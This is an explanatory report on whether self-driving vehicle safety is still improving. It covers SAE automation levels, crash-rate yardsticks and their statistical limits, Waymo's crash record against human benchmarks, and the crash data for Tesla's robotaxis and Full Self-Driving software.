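# Is self-driving safety still improving, and how far do bad weather and rare situations limit it?

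## What do self-driving systems do, and how is their safety measured?

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle for a sustained period. In everyday use, "self-driving" covers two products. One is a private car, such as a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software, that does most of the driving while its owner watches the road and takes over when it makes a mistake. The other is a taxi with nobody at the wheel, such as those run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Companies measure the safety of the two differently, which causes much of the disagreement over whether it is still improving.

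### Who acts when the system fails

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). SAE assigns the levels by who performs the driving task and who performs the "fallback", the response when the system fails or meets conditions it cannot handle, though people often read them as a scale of skill. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early one-page table, has a separate column for the fallback, which is the most important column for safety.

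At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the human supervises. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a legal guide to the standard, says the driver must take over the whole driving task immediately whenever needed. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a "fallback-ready" person must respond when it fails or signals for help. A Level 4 system must provide its own fallback within the conditions its maker designed it for, by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a reasonably safe place. A Level 5 system does the same without the limit on conditions.

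An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. It describes the role SAE expects the human to play, even if the human is doing something else. Someone who reads messages while cruise control holds the speed still counts as the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a supervised Level 2 system. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls it a "partial automation system" in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter about nine crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA suspects that some of those drivers did not know that the conditions had stopped the software from working properly, or that they had to act themselves.

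Driverless operation means that no human in the car or at remote controls is responsible for steering or braking. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo describe the company's taxi service as Level 4, with no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Amazon's Zoox also runs a driverless service, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported its opening in Las Vegas. Baidu's Apollo Go built its own in Chinese cities such as Wuhan. These companies employ remote staff. SAE distinguishes a remote assistant, who advises a car that is driving itself, from a remote driver, who drives it, and California's vehicle regulator has adopted both definitions.

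A supervised car's crash record reflects both the software and the human driver. An alert driver can keep many software errors from causing crashes, so those errors don't appear in the record. A driverless car's record reflects the system, the company that runs it, and everyone else on the road.

### One braking event

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph, about 11 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out between parked vans 20 metres ahead.

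A self-driving system first has to sense its surroundings, using cameras, lidar, radar or some combination of them. A camera records the colour and brightness of light, so it can pick up lane paint, traffic signals and written signs. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer that from the images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and each return gives the distance and direction of one point on a surface. Many thousands of these points form a three-dimensional outline of an object such as a pedestrian, with little or no colour. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency also gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. Its picture is coarser, so it is better at detecting an object and measuring its speed than at identifying it. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla moved to a camera-only approach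 in 2021.

Perception turns these signals into objects, lanes and free road. Here it should detect the pedestrian and estimate their position and walking speed, with some degree of confidence. Where a car has several kinds of sensor, sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths, such as walking on, stopping or stepping back, each with a probability. Planning compares the manoeuvres open to the car and picks one, in this case braking hard in the lane, because swerving would take the car into oncoming traffic. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and keeps correcting it as the car slows. Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several of these jobs, with less distinct boundaries between them.

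If the car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking, it travels a little over 3 metres in that time. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres more, and stops about 6 metres short of the pedestrian. If fog hides the pedestrian until the gap is 12 metres, the same car, with the same software and brakes, hits them at about 10 mph. Prediction, planning and control work as before, but perception starts them too late.

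In a supervised car, the driver can also see and recognise a pedestrian, decide to brake and do so, but this protects the pedestrian only if the driver is looking.

### Where a system may drive

Every self-driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, hours and weather in which its maker designed it to drive. California requires companies to file theirs, and Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is very broad. It lists all roadway types, including freeways and rural roads, all speed limits and all hours. It also lists all rain and fog, and rules out driverless operation only when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The weather entry does not mention flooded roads. The cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, and a car that meets conditions outside its limits should reach a minimal risk condition.

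Waymo's permitted area in California covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judges whether the cars are safe to be on the road, approved this area on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission, which judges the passenger service, gave its approval on 14 August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

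A filed domain describes the conditions that a company designed its cars for and a regulator has approved. It doesn't show how well the cars perform in each condition or what service the company offers on a given day. By March 2025 the DMV had approved a Waymo domain that included freeways, but *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (Insurance Journal, 2025) dates the first public freeway rides to 12 November of that year. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict areas, hours or weather for some or all of its cars at any time.

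### The yardsticks and what they leave out

The crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity per million miles driven. The severity must be stated because companies and police count different crashes. Under a federal reporting order, operators of driverless cars must report any contact that allegedly causes any damage or injury, while police databases mostly cover more serious collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, judged that only 22% of 736 reported automated-driving crashes would probably have been reported to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). For this reason, Waymo focuses on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause serious injury or death, and it counts them regardless of fault.

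Calculating a crash rate also requires a mileage figure, and IIHS could find one only for Waymo. Zoox and the other companies have reported crashes but no comparable rate.

The federal reports can mislead in other ways too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "None" for the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Tow-aways are an unreliable sign of severity because fleets also tow cars that are barely damaged but cannot resume driving themselves. In addition, 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger aboard, so there was nobody inside to hurt. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between automated and human crashes to that alone.

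The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo calculates it from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police, which raises the count by nearly half. It does not correct airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting.

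Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if the units differ. A two-car collision is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a fleet's record counts its own vehicles. According to Waymo, the national police-reported rates in 2022 were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the crash rate makes it look much worse than it is. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a human baseline that counts crashes, about 2.1 per million miles.

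Measured safety can also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison in which Waymo's advantage hardly changed when the benchmark moved from all drivers to those in the newest cars. The choice matters a great deal for Tesla, which derives its "U.S. average" from national mileage and a federal sample of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Tesla's highway figures make FSD look about six times safer than the U.S. average, but only 1.8 times safer than newer Teslas that people drive themselves. Koopman doubts even the lower number, since drivers probably switch FSD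 on for the easier miles, and Tesla counts a crash only if the software was active in the last five seconds, while the federal order uses thirty.

These comparisons mostly leave out bad weather. The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow. A fleet that parks during a storm also adds no crashes or miles, so the storm doesn't affect its crash rate.

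A disengagement is any switch from automated to human control during supervised driving or testing. California collected annual counts for years, and people used them to rank companies. The count treats a cautious tester's routine takeover the same as a near miss, and a company can lower it by choosing easy routes or telling its testers to wait. The California DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the new rules, a company reports a takeover when a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) dates these rules to 28 April 2026. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* also lists stranded vehicles and hard-braking events among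 the new measures.

A critical intervention is a human takeover that someone judges to have prevented a crash or a serious traffic violation. Counting these is a more relevant measure of a supervised system than counting all takeovers, but it depends on guessing what would have happened otherwise, and reviewers may disagree. It also misses errors that no driver caught. Some companies therefore count events that a car can log automatically. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports the company's requests for regulatory exemptions, includes emergency-braking activations and harsh accelerations. Such events are frequent, but their link to injuries is indirect.

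### What "slowing improvement" means

Steady improvement means that the crash rate falls by the same percentage every year. If the rate starts at R and falls by a fraction c each year, it is R × (1 − c)ⁿ after n years. Its logarithm is log R + n × log(1 − c), so the rate follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the percentage cut shrinks over time, improvement is slowing and the line flattens. A plateau is a period in which the cut is too small to distinguish from zero with the available data.

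The period can be a year or an amount of driving, such as the miles needed to double the fleet's total. A hypothetical fleet shows how much this choice matters.

| Year | Total miles so far (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Million miles per crash | Cut since last year | Cut per doubling of total miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% | 20% |
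| 3 | 40 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 160 | 0.51 | 1.95 | 20% | 11% |
| 5 | 640 | 0.41 | 2.44 | 20% | 11% |

This fleet's crash rate falls by a steady 20% a year. Its improvement per doubling of miles drops by almost half after year 3, when the fleet begins to expand faster. Plotted against total miles on an ordinary scale, the curve looks nearly flat at the end, because the first 10 million extra miles cut the rate by 0.20 and the last 480 million cut it by only 0.10. Miles per crash, the measure Tesla prefers, makes progress over the same five years seem to speed up. The yearly figure is more useful for estimating when the cars will reach a given level of safety, and the figure per doubling is more useful for estimating how much further driving experience will improve it.

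According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, the death rate from human driving in the United States has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, even though cars have improved.

In a young fleet a plateau is harder to establish, because serious crashes are few. One of Waymo's worked examples has 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The 95% range for such a count, from chance alone, is roughly 24 to 48, so if a fleet recorded about 34 in each of two successive years over equal mileage, its true crash rate could still have fallen by 20%. The rate can also flatten while the software improves, if the fleet moves onto harder roads or if other people cause a growing share of the remaining crashes, only some of which better software can prevent. Among rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, an airbag or a tow, Jang found that another vehicle struck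 the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car struck another vehicle.

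## Are driverless fleets still getting safer?

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage along with its crashes, so it is the only fleet whose safety trend can be judged with any confidence. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers on the same streets, and its injury-crash rate in the latest quarter was the lowest of the past year. However, its advantage over the human benchmark has barely changed since September 2025. The fleet has had too few crashes to tell whether improvement has slowed or is continuing at a moderate pace.

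### Waymo's published record

Waymo (2023) published its first comparison with human drivers after about 7 million driverless miles. Waymo (2024) opened a public data hub that initially covered about 22 million miles and is updated as new federal crash data come out. Results from these two releases cannot be combined with later ones in a single series because the company changed its method in October 2024.

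According to the hub's release notes (Waymo, 2025), Waymo began to weight the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which are denser and have more crashes. This raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and by 29% for injury crashes (from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles). A fleet with 0.80 injury crashes per million miles would have looked 73% safer than human drivers under the old benchmark and 79% safer under the new one, with no change in its driving. In the same release, Waymo began to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which raised its own total slightly.

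The table therefore starts with a peer-reviewed study of about 57 million miles. In the last four rows, each cell gives Waymo's crashes per million miles, then the human benchmark, then the reduction.

| Data to | Million miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag in any vehicle | Any injury | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 57 | 85% | – | – | eWeek |
| Mid-2025 | nearly 100 | 91% | – | 80% | eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) |
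| September 2025 | 127.2 | 0.02 / 0.23 / 90% | 0.31 / 1.66 / 82% | 0.74 / 3.97 / 81% | Waymo |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.02 / 0.22 / 92% | 0.28 / 1.63 / 83% | 0.71 / 3.90 / 82% | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.01 / 0.23 / 94% | 0.30 / 1.68 / 82% | 0.71 / 3.91 / 82% | Waymo |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 / 95% | 0.29 / 1.61 / 82% | 0.67 / 3.77 / 82% | Waymo |

The reductions for airbag and injury crashes have hardly changed since September 2025, while the fleet's total mileage has more than doubled. The reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 90% to 95% because the number expected from human drivers over the same distance grew from 30 to 58, while Waymo's count was three at all four dates. One more serious crash by June 2026 would have cut the figure from 95% to 93%.

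### The newest miles on their own

A cumulative rate averages all the miles since the service began, so it hides most of any recent change. Subtracting the crash counts for one release from those for the next isolates the newest miles, and the counts can be calculated from the hub's headline figures. If human drivers would have had E crashes and Waymo had W, then Waymo avoided A = E − W crashes, a reduction of r = A/E. So E = A/r and W = E − A. For June 2026, Waymo reports 841 injury crashes avoided and a reduction of 82.12%, so human drivers would have had 1,024 and Waymo had 183. The March figures give 863 and 156. Over the 50.7 million miles between the two releases, Waymo therefore had 27 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 161.

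| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles (95% range) | Human benchmark for these miles | Reduction | Airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 (0.60–0.90) | 4.0 | 81% | 39 |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 (0.43–0.93) | 3.7 | 83% | 9 |
| January–March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 (0.47–0.95) | 3.9 | 83% | 18 |
| April–June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 (0.35–0.77) | 3.2 | 83% | 14 |

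The row for January to March includes all of Atlanta's miles up to that point, because Waymo left the city out of earlier totals. Without Atlanta, the rate for that quarter is 0.65.

Waymo's injury-crash rate in the newest quarter was 28% below its rate up to September 2025. The human benchmark for the same miles also fell by about 20%, which suggests that the cars were driving on safer streets. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers therefore rose only from 81% to 83%. Airbag crashes show no trend.

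The ranges in the table come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. A count of n typically varies by about √n through chance alone, so 27 crashes could easily have been 22 or 32. Even a fall as large as the 28% drop in the raw rate would happen by chance about one time in seven.

Detecting a 20% change takes far more driving. Suppose the true rate falls by 20% between two periods of equal mileage, with n₁ crashes in the first and 0.8n₁ in the second. The logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a variance of about 1/n₁ + 1/(0.8n₁), or 2.25/n₁. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% standard, (ln 0.8)² must be at least 7.85 times that variance, so n₁ must be at least about 355. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each period would need about 530 million miles, which would take Waymo more than two and a half years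 at its spring 2026 pace. Comparing two neighbouring quarters would reliably detect only falls of about 60% or more in the injury crash rate. For airbag crashes, each period would need about 1.2 billion miles.

### What a run without crashes can prove

Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes did not rise in the 144 million miles after September 2025. Statisticians interpret such runs with the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the crash rate at about 3/N after N miles without such a crash. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the probability of no crash in N miles is e^(−λN). The upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%, which gives λN = ln 20 ≈ 3.

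The upper bound for the latest 144 million miles is 0.021 serious crashes per million miles, about a tenth of the human benchmark. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but weaker evidence that they are improving. Even if the crash rate had stayed constant, there would be about a 10% chance of all three serious crashes falling in the first 127 million miles. The recent count may also be incomplete, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

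The rule also shows that a 100% reduction can mean little in a new city. The hub lists that figure for serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's serious-crash rate in Los Angeles is probably less than a third of the human rate, but in Atlanta it could still be higher than the human rate. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Human drivers with that average would also have had none about 30% of the time.

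In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet that drove this far without a death would have shown, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, 271 million miles, but they have been involved in fatal crashes. The transport writer David Zipper counted two in about 127 million miles (*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Bloomberg, 2026).

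Zipper cites Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who divides Waymo's miles by the deaths in crashes involving its cars. He gets about 64 million miles per death, worse than American drivers' 80 million. The Argument's rebuttal, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, points out that the two figures use different units. The human figure divides all the miles everyone drove by all the deaths. The Waymo figure counts a whole death against one car, though seven cars were in one of the crashes and three vehicles in the other. Human drivers go about 56 million miles per vehicle involved in a fatal crash. In the first Waymo crash, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the second, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and a different car then struck and killed the rider.

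Waymo's two fatal-crash involvements in 127 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The human rate on the same basis is about 1.8, so Waymo's could be much lower or about three times as high. Both sides of the dispute accept that there have been too few deaths to settle it. Koopman, the safety engineer, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

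### Why the advantage has stayed flat

One explanation is that other people's mistakes limit how far injury crashes can fall. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and the company has reduced them by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. Jang found that driverless cars in serious rear-end crashes are mostly the ones that other vehicles hit. If better software eliminated every injury crash except the rear-end ones, Waymo's overall reduction would rise from 82% to only 91%.

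If this explanation is right, crashes that a careful driver can usually prevent should still be falling, while other crashes should be holding steady. The hub's figures by crash type allow a rough test of this.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers, to September 2025 | Waymo | Expected, October 2025–June 2026 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, sideways contact, single vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist | 376 | 33 (9%) | 369 | 20 (5%) |
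| Rear-end, secondary and all others | 129 | 61 (47%) | 150 | 69 (46%) |

The pattern fits this explanation. In the first group, Waymo's crashes fell from 9% to 5% of the human number, while in the second they stayed just under half. The second group made up more than three-quarters of Waymo's recent injury crashes, so it largely determines the total. But the evidence is weak, because chance would produce a fall as large as the first group's about one time in ten, and this grouping is only one of several possible ones. Some rear-end crashes are also avoidable, since a car that brakes more smoothly gives the driver behind more time to react.

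Another explanation is that Waymo has moved onto harder roads, which would cancel out the gains from better software. In a June 2026 post, Waymo describes airport service, a unified Bay Area service area and the addition of Atlanta, and it regards its steady results in these conditions as a success. The human benchmark gives the harder-roads explanation little support. Around San Francisco, the benchmark was 7.9 injury crashes per million miles up to September 2025 but only about 5.6 for the miles added since, probably because the service had spread to quieter parts of the region.

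The changing mix of cities has held down the overall reduction somewhat, however. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Los Angeles provided 30% of the newest quarter's miles, up from 20% before October 2025. Between September 2025 and June 2026, the cumulative reduction rose by about three points in Los Angeles and Austin and by one in San Francisco, and it stayed at 71% in Phoenix, while the overall figure rose by less than one point. Freeways don't explain the flat ratio, since the hub compares only surface streets. Waymo has also suspended service in storms, which keeps some of the hardest hours out of its record.

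It is also possible that the software itself is improving more slowly. Relative to the benchmark, the injury-crash rate since October 2025 is 8% lower than before, with a 95% range from 31% lower to 23% higher. The midpoints of the earlier and later driving are about a year apart, so these numbers fit both a steady 20% cut every year and no improvement at all. The breakdown by crash type gives reason to doubt that progress has stopped, but Waymo's data cannot yet rule that out.

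### An outside check

Until July 2026, most comparisons between Waymo and human drivers came from Waymo's own researchers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent comparison. The institute took federal reports of automated-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and discarded crashes in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real collision took place. This eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes.

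The researchers then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, and left out those where someone complained of pain but walked away. Waymo had 89 such crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. Its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles over the period, and human drivers in the same places drove about 222 billion.

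Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, though with only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had begun limited service only in 2024. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost identical to the company's own figure.

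The San Francisco result looks weak beside Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes there, but it covers police-reportable crashes, most of which injure nobody. Waymo argues in its release notes that Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That could explain part of the gap, though Waymo has an interest in the argument.

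The study combines four years of data, so it cannot show whether the cars are improving. IIHS concluded that the federal system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. It wants NHTSA to make every company report its miles, and to record injuries and airbags the same way other federal crash databases do. Waymo supports these proposals, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), while legislation that might include a national data repository remains stalled in Congress.

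### Objections to the comparison

Some of the objections in Zipper's article have weakened since it appeared, six months before the IIHS study. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument replied that anyone can download the crash data. It also quoted the journalist Timothy Lee, who regularly checks how Waymo classifies its crashes and could think of nothing obvious that the company was withholding. Lee agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis, and IIHS has now done some of it and reached a similar result.

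Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use fast arterial roads and highways. Waymo's benchmark is local, and San Francisco's streets have more crashes per mile than the country as a whole, so the objection is less serious than it would be if the benchmark were a national average. It still limits how far the results generalise, because a good record on city streets is not evidence of safety on freeways.

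Koopman objected that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, which could lower its injury count. The Argument replied that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the size of the overall reduction. Waymo also counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, so a crash can count as an injury crash even when the Waymo is empty.

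Another objection, from Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, is that a safety claim is incomplete without details of the help people give the cars remotely. Waymo pointed to an audit by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance followed industry standards. But an audit of procedures doesn't measure how often the cars send requests for help, which would show how much of the safety record depends on people. The crash rate covers the cars and their remote assistants together, so the comparison with human drivers holds as long as remote assistance keeps up with the fleet's growth.

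The most important objection to the trend is that the software keeps changing. Liu and Koopman both question whether crashes under an old version are evidence about the current one, and Koopman suggests that companies should reset the count after every major update. Waymo replies that it tests and reviews each major update before release. But resetting the count would leave too little data to judge a new version. Even a full quarter yields only about 30 injury crashes, and a harmful update could raise the rate by half without the increase being distinguishable from chance. Some faults would not appear in the crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have been the cause.

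Zipper also warns that total crashes could rise. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers but increased driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. But Waymo's measured safety gain is much larger. Its injury-crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, so passengers would have to travel more than five times as far to cancel the benefit. The calculation changes for people who would otherwise have taken a train or a bus, which are much safer than cars.

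### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that by September the service ran in six cities in Texas and Florida, mostly without monitors. California still requires monitors in the Bay Area.

The most detailed count of the crashes comes from Brad Munchen, a Tesla critic who writes as Motorhead. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found 24 driverless Tesla crashes in the federal reports through September 2026, over nearly 2 million miles. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. In July, Tesla's AI chief said that its driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000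 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Munchen's count includes six crashes from May and June.

The crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars seems to have halved, from roughly 20 per million miles up to the end of July to about 10 in August and September. These rates use Tesla's own mileage figures, which put the fleet's total at 380,000 miles by late July, more than 1 million by 3 September and nearly 2 million by the end of that month. The crash counts are so small that the uncertainty ranges of the two rates overlap, and Tesla has not published mileage by month or by city. The apparent fall conflicts with Munchen's argument that crashes have grown faster than miles, but it doesn't bear on his figures for the supervised software on private cars.

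His headline claim that the robotaxis are less safe than human drivers is not established either. Their rate of 12 reported crashes per million miles is well above the national rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, but the federal reports include many bumps that no driver would report. If IIHS's 22% share applied to Tesla, only about five of the 24 crashes would count, or fewer than three per million miles. The true share is probably higher, because the reporting rules have left out some of the most minor crashes since June 2025.

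Those rules also make it hard to compare companies. A crash without injuries now has to be reported if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself. A company must therefore report a light bump if its car hits another car, but not if another car hits it. Expensive sensors make damage more likely to exceed $1,000, as IIHS notes, so a scrape that damages a Waymo's lidar unit may have to be reported when a similar scrape on a camera-only Tesla does not.

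The written narrative in a crash report can change what the crash appears to show. Munchen found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the Tesla, three of them since the cars went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took control. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. In two, it also left the remote operator out of the field for the driver, so only the narrative showed who was steering. Munchen found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. NHTSA blacks out addresses in the narratives, and companies can ask it to withhold the text as confidential. Waymo publishes the dates and locations of its crashes, so outsiders can match them to police records.

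Injury crashes would give a fairer comparison, but there are hardly any. Munchen's account mentions one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. One injury crash in about 2 million miles is consistent with any rate from 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. That range includes Waymo's rate of 0.67 and ends just below 3.25, the human benchmark Waymo uses in Austin. A second injury crash would have raised the upper end to 3.6, above that benchmark.

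## Are supervised systems and driver-assistance features still improving?

Some systems are improving, while others show no measurable gain. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had about 40% fewer airbag crashes per city mile in 2025 than in 2024, and the 2026 figures suggest further improvement. Its highway crash rate has not measurably fallen. Automatic emergency braking is improving slowly from one generation of cars to the next. Insurer-funded researchers have found no convincing evidence that partial automation (Level 2) prevents crashes.

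### Tesla's crash record by quarter

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard counts "major" and "minor" collisions by type of road for cars with its Hardware 4 computer. A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, and minor if none fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The counts cover January to October in both 2024 and 2025, because Tesla then froze the data for an audit with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

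The table below shows miles per major collision, with the number of collisions in brackets. "City" means every road that is not a highway.

| Period | City: million miles per major collision | Highway: million miles per major collision | All roads | City share of miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 1.7 (6) | 27.4 (1) | 5.3 | 27% |
| April–June 2024 | 1.5 (31) | 9.4 (11) | 3.5 | 31% |
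| July–September 2024 | 1.9 (24) | 7.9 (12) | 3.9 | 32% |
| October 2024 | 2.0 (16) | 12.5 (5) | 4.5 | 34% |
| January–March 2025 | 3.1 (48) | 10.7 (25) | 5.7 | 36% |
| April–June 2025 | 2.6 (73) | 8.1 (40) | 4.5 | 37% |
| July–September 2025 | 3.1 (85) | 8.7 (51) | 5.2 | 37% |
| October 2025 | 3.2 (34) | 6.6 (26) | 4.7 | 38% |

In city driving, the major-collision rate fell 41% from 2024 to 2025, from 0.58 to 0.34 per million miles. Over the same period, the rate for Teslas that people drove themselves, with emergency braking and similar aids, fell only 3%, so safer streets don't explain the change. Minor collisions in the city also fell about 40%.

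The improvement in city driving came in a single step between October 2024 and early 2025, when Tesla released version 13 of the software. The collision rate then stayed between 0.32 and 0.39 per million miles for the rest of 2025. Each period had 34 to 85 collisions, so a gradual improvement of 10% or 15% could have gone undetected, but another step of the same size would have been visible.

On highways the rate rose by 17%, from 0.101 to 0.118 per million miles. The 2024 data include only 29 highway collisions, and the 95% range for the change runs from a 22% fall to a 75% rise. Minor highway collisions fell by 6%, which could also be due to chance. The highway data therefore show no measurable improvement.

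### How a change of roads hides progress

Tesla's most recent overall figure is one major collision every 6.0 million miles in North America, up from the 5.5 million that the parts seller EVANNEX gave as Tesla's figure a few months earlier. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Tesla's October 2026 update lists 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles over the previous twelve months.

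These averages combine city and highway driving, and the mixture is changing. Motorhead notes that the city share in Tesla's safety reports rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. Suppose a system has the 2025 rates above, 0.118 major collisions per million highway miles and 0.340 per million city miles. With 36% of its miles in the city, its overall rate is

0.64 × 0.118 + 0.36 × 0.340 = 0.198 per million miles, or one collision every 5.05 million miles.

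Now suppose the software improves by 5% on both kinds of road, to 0.112 and 0.323, while the city share rises to 42%:

0.58 × 0.112 + 0.42 × 0.323 = 0.201 per million miles, or one collision every 4.98 million miles.

The average gets slightly worse although both parts got better. If the software did not change, the shift in roads would raise the overall rate by nearly 7%.

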